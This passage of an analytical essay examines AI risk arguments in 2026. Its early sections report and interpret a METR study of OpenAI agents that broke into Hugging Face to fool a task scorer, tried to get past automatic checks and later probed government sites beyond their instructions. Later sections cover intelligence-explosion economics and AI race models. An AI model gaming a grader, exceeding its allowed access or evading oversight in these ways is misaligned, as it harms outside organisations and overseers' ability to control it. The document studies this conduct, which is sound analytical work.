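Several of METR's findings fit this criticism. The agents shared discoveries freely, usually with no benefit to their own tasks, and METR noticed no free riding, whereas Marwell and Ames found some among their students. The agents often tried to get past automatic checks but gave little thought to hiding from people, although people were the ones who could stop them. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did. A theory in which agents protect their goals from interference would not predict that they would share so freely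 and think so little about hiding from people.

Some commenters on METR's report blame the test. Agents had instructions to hack and a warning that other methods would fail, and many had a task they could not complete. METR agrees that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. Unlike the general thesis, these circumstances help predict when the trouble started and which agents began it.

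But an explanation based on the agents' circumstances can include an instrumental motive. Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to pass, and access was useful for that. The thesis describes a tendency, and circumstances determine how strong it is and what holds it back, much as the air determines what happens to Mill's balloon. Arepo's criticism counts against those who expected the thesis alone to describe what agents would do.

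### Dangerous steps in a hopeless plan

*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that AI systems may seek power in dangerous ways before they have a reasonable chance of taking over. Arguments about AI takeover usually overlook this danger because they assume that a system will try only if it has such a chance. Models may acquire a tendency to seek power for its own sake from the characters they learn to imitate or from reinforcement learning. They may also be very good at tasks with a clear test of success, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a step serves a larger plan. Such a model could skilfully carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no plausible chance of working.

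The Hugging Face attack resembles this in some ways. Agents often joined without a clear account of how the attack would help them, hoping to find something interesting. They broke into a real company to learn how to deceive a scorer, but the scorer wasn't running. METR couldn't find out why some of them thought Hugging Face might be hosting the practice programs.

The agents had good reason to expect the scorer's check, since one participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the test's published code does penalise answers obtained in the wrong way. Trying a plan that is unlikely to work doesn't prove poor judgement either. An agent with an impossible task expects to fail if it does nothing, so a plan with a 1% chance of success is worth trying if the agent doesn't care about the harm. It could also try the attack first and still submit the answer it already had if the attack failed.

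Taylor's account also requires agents to want power for no further purpose, and most agents in the sample gave a purpose. The 44 that were exploring in case they found something useful come closest, but exploring is often sensible for an agent that has run out of other ideas. Taylor's point about agents having more skill than judgement fits the incident better than the point about wanting power for its own sake. It also weakens one reassurance in the previous section's list of conditions, because a system that misjudges its chances may try to seize power well before it can win, and the attempt could do serious damage.

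### Telling the readings apart

The transcripts can't show which of the three readings is right, because all three predict agents that break into things. Their predictions differ for other situations, so researchers could rerun the test in a sealed copy of the environment, with an imitation of the outside company, and change one thing at a time. Arepo doesn't offer a finished alternative, so the middle column of this table assumes that the agents were responding mainly to one another and to a test about hacking.

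| Change to the test | Access was a means to the goal | Agents responded to peers and setting | Agents had a taste for power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn that the answer they have will pass | Few join | Many join | Many join |
| No other agent asks for help | Many join | Few join | Many join |
| The task isn't about hacking, but access would help as much | Many join | Few join | Many join |

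The first change is the most informative test of instrumental convergence. If agents stopped looking for access once they knew it could not raise their scores, they had been seeking it as a means to higher scores. If they kept looking for it even with no other agents around, Taylor's reading would gain considerable support. Real agents may well have a mixture of motives. The size of each change's effect would then show how much each motive contributed.

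Researchers could also ask the agents beforehand how likely the attack was to succeed, and compare their estimates with what happened. This would help separate Taylor's point about judgement from the point about a taste for power. Agents that expected a 50% chance of success when they had practically none would be misguided even if their motives were purely instrumental.

OpenAI's records may already contain a rough natural experiment, because the agents didn't choose their tasks and a mistake in the test made some tasks impossible. METR says that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. If agents with possible tasks were much less likely to look for outside help, need must have been an important cause. The comparison would be cleanest for the period before the agents found one another, since after that an agent that didn't need help might have joined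 in to help the others. Impossible tasks may also differ from possible ones in other ways, such as the kind of program involved.

The main model cannot currently be retested. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted researchers' access, so METR could not question it or test it under other conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, though it made up only about 5% of the agents involved. Testing it could at least show whether one of the models that took part in the attack would do so again when it had nothing to gain.

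## The intelligence explosion and the returns to research

To take control from people and keep it, an AI system would have to be far more capable than its rivals, and an intelligence explosion is one way it could become so. Good argued for one in 1965, in a short passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

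The conclusion doesn't follow without another premise about how much each improvement in AI helps researchers, human or artificial, to make the next one. Like Malthus's essay, the argument depends on an assumed rate. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 1 and designs a machine with an ability of 1.5, which designs one of 1.75, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 2.

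### The threshold

Economists who study technological progress have a standard equation for this:

rate of improvement = A^φ × E^λ.

Here A is the level of AI software, which can be thought of as the amount of work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and E is research effort. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects future progress. If φ is positive, better software makes further improvements easier to find. If it is negative, further improvements get harder to find because the easy ones are found first.

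While people do the research, E depends on hiring. If AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(φ + λ). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). This rate rises as the software improves if φ + λ is more than 1, and falls if φ + λ is less than 1.

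With λ = 1 and φ = 0.2, the growth rate rises by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2) each time A doubles. With φ = −0.5, it falls by about 29% (a factor of 2^(−0.5)). The gap becomes very large over ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better.

| φ, with λ = 1 | Growth rate after each doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% higher | 5.8 years |
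| 0 | Unchanged | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 29% lower | 75 years |

With φ = 0.2, the equation also implies that A becomes infinite in less than eight years, much as von Foerster's equation implies that the human population becomes infinite this November. Software can't be infinitely good, so φ or λ would have to fall at some point. An explosion needs φ + λ to stay above 1 for long enough to matter, which might be ten doublings or only two.

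### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence against an explosion comes from the history of research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in various technologies by dividing each technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Productivity had fallen in almost every case they studied. Maintaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

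Thorstad relies on these findings in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which argues that defenders of the explosion assume an extraordinary rate of growth without giving extraordinary evidence for it. It also argues that some part of the research process is likely to become a bottleneck, that hardware has physical limits, and that more computing power may bring disappointing gains in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, for example, computing power has grown exponentially while performance has improved only linearly.

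An intelligence explosion can happen even if research productivity falls. With φ = 0.2, research productivity falls by 43% each time A doubles. But the number of AI researchers also doubles, so growth speeds up by about 15% (2 × 0.57 ≈ 1.15). Growth slows only if a doubling of the technology cuts research productivity by more than half.

By that standard, Bloom's cases differ. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research productivity fell 18-fold, a loss of only about 13% per doubling. If denser chips had supplied the research effort in proportion to their density, progress in chips would have accelerated. In the American economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity cut research productivity by nearly 90%, far too much for progress to accelerate in this way. Bloom and colleagues therefore give a good reason to expect φ to be below 1, but their results don't show which side of the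 threshold AI software is on.

Thorstad's point about chess is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale. Each 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. The argument depends on how much research a better system does, which neither scale measures. Thorstad's complaint about the burden of proof is harder to answer. Someone who predicts ten rapid doublings needs evidence that the returns will hold up throughout, and nobody has any evidence about software a thousand times better than today's.

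### Estimates for software

Researchers who estimate the returns directly usually combine the two exponents into

r = λ / (1 − φ).

The value r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. As long as φ is below 1, r is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. In the table, r is 1.25 in the case with φ = 0.2 and 0.67 in the case with φ = −0.5.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. They got roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records, and roughly 1.4 for programs that recognise images. They considered the data too poor to show whether software in general is above the threshold. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software in 2025, with a central value of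 1.2. From this and other guesses, they estimated a chance of about 60% that automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten.

Those percentages are only as reliable as the range behind them, which includes both rapid acceleration and a steady slowdown. Past data may also overstate the gains from software research. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), examined why training AI became so much more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain they could account for came from the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers over older designs grows with computing power. Part of the apparent return to research therefore came from buying more chips, and a lab that improved its software on a fixed stock of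 chips might gain less.

### Chips, experiments and stubborn tasks

The threshold also assumes that research effort grows in proportion to A. If AI did 90% of the work of developing a model at a hundred times the usual speed, and people did the rest at the usual speed, development would take 0.9/100 + 0.1, or about 11%, of the original time, making it roughly nine times faster. Even if the AI's share took no time at all, development would be only ten times faster. Effort can therefore keep growing in proportion to A only if every important part of the work is automated before long.

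Experiments are the most obvious candidate for such a part. Researchers test an idea by training models with it, which takes chips and time, and a million AI researchers with only enough chips for a thousand would spend most of their time waiting for results. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that this need not stop an explosion, because better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and smarter researchers would choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. These improvements would help less with ideas that work only at large scale, as was largely true of transformers.

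In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how far researchers can substitute for computing power, using data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model the two were substitutes, so a lab with plenty of researchers could manage with fewer chips. When they accounted for the growing amount of computing power that experiments on leading models need, the two became complements, and extra researchers achieved little without extra chips. Whether the data support or count against an intelligence explosion therefore depends on a choice between two reasonable assumptions.

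Chips are a bottleneck only if their number stays fixed, and it hasn't, partly because developers compete with each other. But growth that relies on new chips can't go faster than companies can build factories and power stations, unless AI speeds up that construction too.

### AI research in 2026

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop were divided on automated AI research. Some thought it could lead to a rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as one more software tool for researchers. Much more evidence is now available, and the evidence from one leading company favours the first view.

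Anthropic gave METR about eleven weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of the estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, and found no bottleneck to progress.

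This surprised people who knew the subject well. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

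Outsiders can check very little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which matter more than anything else to whether the speed-up will continue. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

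The published case rests largely on benchmark scores. Chan and Huamani describe METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself a few weeks earlier. The safety report for its newest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, even though AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to the technology site Decrypt, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed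 to more computing power and investment.

AI can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much. If programming takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project still takes 70% as long, plus the time people spend checking the code.

On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed since the October report, but both statements could also have been true at the same time. If each new model takes 50% more work than the last, and AI help lets the staff do 50% more work, models will keep arriving at the same pace, whereas without AI each would take 50% longer. AI would then be a major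 factor in every gain, even though progress would not be accelerating.

An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a company's detailed report, and METR had more access to Anthropic than any outsider has described having to Google DeepMind. AI has probably made research at Anthropic considerably faster, and probably nobody outside Google knows how much it has sped up research there.

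### Fast progress and the returns

METR's measurements of public models are easier to check. In November, METR reported that the length of the software tasks these models can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget and companies could no longer increase that share so quickly. No slowdown had appeared by November. The rate didn't clearly rise during the year either, but METR had switched to new, harder tasks, so the comparison is rough.

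Epoch AI analyzed several measures of capability and also linked the faster progress to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A new training method can speed up progress for a few years even if AI has done none of the research.

Even if AI did cause the speed-up, the speed of progress can't show which side of the threshold the software is on. Suppose two labs each double the quality of their software every year. One has to double its research effort every six months to do this, which gives an r of 0.5. The other has to double its effort only every two years, which gives an r of 2. Their progress looks identical from outside. If AI took over the research in both labs, and effort grew only as fast as the software improved, progress would slow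 down in the first lab and speed up in the second.

An acceleration like the one at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either, because AI can raise research effort very quickly while it is taking over work from people. In the unfavourable case, with λ = 1 and φ = −0.5, the same effort produces only 35% of the previous growth rate after A doubles. But if effort rises sixfold over that doubling because AI has become useful for new jobs, the growth rate roughly doubles (6 × 0.35 = 2.1). Once AI does all the work, it has no more jobs to take over, so effort grows only in proportion to A and the growth rate falls by 29% with each further doubling of A.

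Google's steady pace doesn't rule out an explosion either. If people still limit the speed of most of the work, better software hardly increases research effort, and an explosion wouldn't have started yet even if φ were 0.2. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that is right, the favourable and unfavourable cases could look much the same until then.

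Estimating the returns to research requires measuring both effort and progress, and AI has made effort harder to measure. A lab can count its staff and chips, but it has no obvious way to convert ten thousand AI agents into an equivalent number of researchers. Staff estimates of how much faster they work with AI are unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. People may be no better at judging today's tools, which are far more capable. When Anthropic used a staff survey in its February risk report, METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because such answers are often badly calibrated.

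A lab could get a better estimate by giving similar research teams the same chips and problems but AI models of different ages. If a model whose software is twice as good lets a team find improvements twice as fast, research effort is growing as fast as A. The lab could then check how much harder improvements have become to find by having the same model try to improve both last year's software and this year's.

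## The race argument and the record of races

A company could conclude that an intelligence explosion was close and still keep going, because it expected a rival to get there first if it stopped. This can happen even if no developer is reckless by nature and every developer would prefer that all of them be careful. A developer that spends longer on safety is more likely to lose the race, so they all spend less time on it than they would like.

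### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) turns this argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

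Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of building a successful AI. If one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, it will win 59.5% of the time and succeed in 90% of those cases, which raises its chance of success to 53.6%. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep lowering their safety levels until they reach 0.5. Neither gains by going lower, since a team that dropped to 0.4 would succeed only 23.8% of the time, compared with 25% if it stayed at 0.5. Half of these races end in disaster, and each team's chance of success is half what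 it would have been with total safety.

For n teams, the safety level at which nobody gains by a further cut is

s = µ / (e × n),

or total safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the risk of disaster in the example rises from 50% to 80%. A higher µ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more to the result and skimping on precautions matters less.

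In this model, teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Suppose everyone knows that one team has a capability of 0.7 and the other 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can win by choosing anything below 0.4, and a 39% chance of success is better than none. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, so that its rival would have to go below zero to overtake it. The race then ends in disaster 80% of the time. A leader with a bigger advantage can be more careful, but the gap between two teams averages only a third, so the average risk is 67%.

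| Two teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but every AI company knows something about its own capabilities. Once teams have that knowledge, sharing it with each other can raise or lower the risk, as the second and third rows show. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust teams would need for any agreement to slow down.

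*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a later model in which information can also either raise or lower the risk, because rivals may discover that they are far apart or close together. In this model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

### When catching up makes a race safer

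In the first model, the teams choose once, and the race is more dangerous when they are close rivals. That result changes if they can wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better.

A state's position affects its choice. Suppose, for example, that a state counts a disaster that hits both sides as a loss of 1 and losing the race as a loss of 0.6.

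| The state's position | Result of waiting | Result of rushing | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | Never wins | Wins 10%, disaster 20% | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Close behind | Wins 10% | Wins 40%, disaster 20% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Level | Wins 50% | Wins 60%, disaster 20% | 0.30 | 0.32 |

A state that is far behind waits because rushing would hardly help, but one that is close behind takes the risk of rushing. Once it draws level, it waits again because it has a good chance of winning without rushing. If it considered losing the race to be only 30% as bad as a disaster, it would wait in all three positions.

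Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival isn't very capable, the trailing rival avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. When they are very hostile and the trailing rival is fairly capable, it is willing to cut corners even while behind, so the danger falls if it catches up. American limits on selling advanced chips to China could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind they leave Chinese developers.

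Safety research can also backfire in this model. Suppose it halves the chance that rushing causes a disaster, from 20% to 10%, and that a state that is level still wins 60% of the time by rushing. Its expected loss from rushing falls to 0.28, so it now rushes, and the chance that it causes a disaster rises from zero to 10%.

### The conditions

The race argument gives strong reason to expect dangerous corner-cutting only if these conditions hold:

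- Most of the prize goes to the winner.
- Precautions really do cost speed. Some don't. Training language models to follow instructions, for example, made them more useful as well as easier to control.
- The rivals believe they are close enough for cutting corners to change who wins.
- Nobody can verify that the others are holding back, or make them do so.
- The players discount a shared disaster. They may doubt that it will happen, consider losing nearly as bad, or ignore the harm to everyone outside the race.

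The last condition matters a great deal in the first model. If the two teams in the original example had an enmity of 0.1 instead of 1, both would choose total safety. A government can also meet this condition by mistake, by leaving the danger from its own systems out of its calculation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises a belief that makes this mistake, namely that a country becomes more secure by racing ahead without safety measures.

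Prestige can partly substitute for the first condition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on the space race, which the United States and the Soviet Union both pursued partly for prestige. Landing on the Moon first did not give the United States control over what the Soviet Union did next.

A laboratory experiment gives some idea of how people behave under such conditions. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. This risk was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always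 chose unsafe development, depending on the version of the game.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players were about as unsafe with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%. The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. Seeing an opponent play unsafely nearly doubled the odds that a player would do so next. Players also tended to take fewer risks when they were ahead, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

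These patterns are suggestive at best, because the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment shows how people respond to a rival but gives little evidence of whether they would endanger everyone else to win. If the patterns are real, restraint may spread as recklessness does, provided that rivals can see it.

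### Rules on pollution

American lawmakers feared a race to the bottom when they set national clean air standards in 1970. They worried that states would keep relaxing their pollution rules to compete for factories until no state had effective rules.

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described something close to the opposite, which he called the "California effect". California had set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers needed such a large market, so they built cleaner cars for it, and once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere. Congress raised the national standards to California's level in 1990, and more than a dozen states have since chosen to follow California's rules instead of the federal ones. German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for America supported stricter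 standards in Europe, where some competitors had not yet done the engineering.

Two of the conditions for a race to the bottom were missing. California could enforce its rule by keeping dirty cars out, whatever other states did, and precautions were cheap compared with the value of the market. A 1995 review by Adam Jaffe and colleagues found that complying with environmental rules made up only about 2% of total costs in most American industries, too little to make many factories move.

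The California effect works best for rules about products. A state can ban cars that pollute, but it can't easily ban clean cars made in another state's dirty factories, so competition for factories is a harder test. In the 1980s the Reagan administration returned many environmental responsibilities to the states. John List and Shelby Gerking found no general decline in environmental quality afterwards. But Neal Woods found in 2006 that states relaxed their enforcement of surface mining rules when it was stricter than their competitors'. Surface mining fits the race argument's conditions well, because buyers don't care how a mine treats the land around it, and a small difference in cost can determine who sells the coal.

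A government with a large market could ban the sale of unsafe AI models there, and developers would have good reason to comply. But a sales ban would not stop a system from escaping during testing, before it goes on sale, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that 10 countries might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a future president might face as many as 25. This was a race argument, in which each new nuclear state would give its neighbours a reason to follow. More than sixty years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

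But the forecast was conditional. Kennedy had said this might happen "unless we are successful" in limiting the spread, and governments then worked hard to limit it. Most countries signed the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors checked that those without weapons weren't diverting nuclear material. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

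This record is evidence that a race can stop when somebody removes its conditions, and weaker evidence that the race would have stopped anyway. The prize also differed from the one in the AI models, because most countries had no hope of dominating the world with a few bombs and could get much of the protection they wanted from an ally.

The United States and the Soviet Union, which did hope to get ahead, kept racing. The world's stock of warheads roughly doubled after Kennedy spoke, to about 70,000 in 1986, and has since fallen to about 12,000. Inspections helped with the later reductions, but mistrust and a change of Soviet leadership strongly affected when they became possible.

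False beliefs were enough to drive parts of this race. Physicists began work on the American bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to building one, and one of the physicists, Joseph Rotblat, left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed. In 1960 Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and within a year satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. Contrary to the first model's result, better information removed a reason to race here by revealing that the rivals were far apart, but the United States still went on to build a thousand new missiles.

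### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union soon began a large secret expansion of its own biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The programme became widely known only after scientists defected and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

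Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed that the Americans had stopped, and no inspector could have told them whether they were right. The lack of verification both let the Soviet Union cheat and made its leaders suspect that everyone else was cheating too.

But only the Soviet Union raced. The Americans did not restart their biological weapons programme, partly because they didn't know how large the Soviet one was and partly because they already had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. A government that thinks the prize is worthless can hold back alone, but it can't count on its rival to do the same.

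These cases are hand-picked, but they suggest that verification and enforcement matter more than good intentions. Ostrom's experiments with shared resources suggested the same, though her players also did surprisingly well through communication alone.

### What AI developers have done

Statements about safety are weaker evidence of a company's intentions than costly acts, because a company that intends to race can make them as easily as one that doesn't. Suppose half of all companies would slow down for safety. If 90% of those companies call for a slowdown, but so do 80% of the others, hearing such a call raises the probability that a company would slow down only from 50% to 53%. If 60% of the companies that would slow down would also give up three months of sales, but only 10% of the others would, seeing a company do so raises the probability from 50% to 86%.

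Anthropic's conduct is some of the clearest evidence for the race argument. In 2023 it promised to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. This bears on the verification condition, because a company that can't rely on others to stop has less reason to stop itself. The withdrawal is stronger evidence than a speech would be, because it somewhat damaged Anthropic's reputation for caution. Kaplan's explanation is weaker evidence, since a company that found its promise inconvenient for other reasons could have said the same thing.

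On 18 August, OpenAI acted the other way and announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as reasons the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. OpenAI paused again in September after more of its agents exceeded their instructions, some of them on government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, this second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both the training and evaluation of its most capable models.

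On 28 September OpenAI also delayed a new version of Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. This is direct evidence that safety and performance sometimes conflict, as the race argument requires.

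These pauses are only weak evidence against the strongest version of the argument, in which no company can risk stopping, because they were short. At the pace METR measured in November, eleven days is about a tenth of the time it takes for the length of task that leading models can handle to double. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped during the September pause, the tasks its models could handle at the end would have been only about 7% shorter than otherwise.

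OpenAI also had reasons to stop that had little to do with avoiding a shared disaster. Its agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and any company would want to fix that for its own protection. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that the company had closed its $200-a-month subscription to new customers to save capacity. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training, since it may be able to use some of the chips to serve paying customers.

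Other reports from the same weeks suggest that competition was still shaping OpenAI's decisions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and raising that money would make the delay less of a sacrifice.

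Anthropic, meanwhile, was planning a share sale that could value it at more than $2 trillion. If investors were sure that one company would take nearly the whole prize, and knew which one, they would probably not value both companies so highly. They might if each had a fair chance at a much larger prize, so the valuations show only that investors consider the race undecided. An intelligence explosion would make the first condition more likely to hold, because a lead of a few months could then grow instead of disappearing.

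### Racing to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes how this happens through recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

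This resembles the California effect, with talented employees in place of car buyers. It would weaken the conflict between safety and speed by making precautions attractive to staff. But Anthropic can't stop a rival from training a model the way California could keep a carmaker out of its market. The evidence is also mostly Amodei's recollection, and he concedes that the method works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up everyone else.

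One practice has spread in roughly this way. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, without waiting for rivals to agree. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations. This is the most important development for the verification condition, because a company can hold back with more confidence if someone it trusts can see that its rivals are holding back too. The spread of the practice is not decisive evidence for Amodei's mechanism, because OpenAI had just had the industry's worst accident and needed outside approval regardless of what Anthropic did.

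Access doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop anything, and neither does the agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. Basu describes it as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. President Trump called it "morally binding". The biological weapons treaty had the force of law and still failed for lack of inspectors, whereas the White House agreement provides for evaluators but sets no penalty if they find a problem.

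### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories didn't promise to stop work. Their letter shows that many people inside the companies believe that the enforcement condition holds and that they can't fix it from inside. Employees take some risk when they criticise their industry in public, which makes the letter better evidence than a company's press release. With so many signatures, though, the risk to each signatory was probably small.

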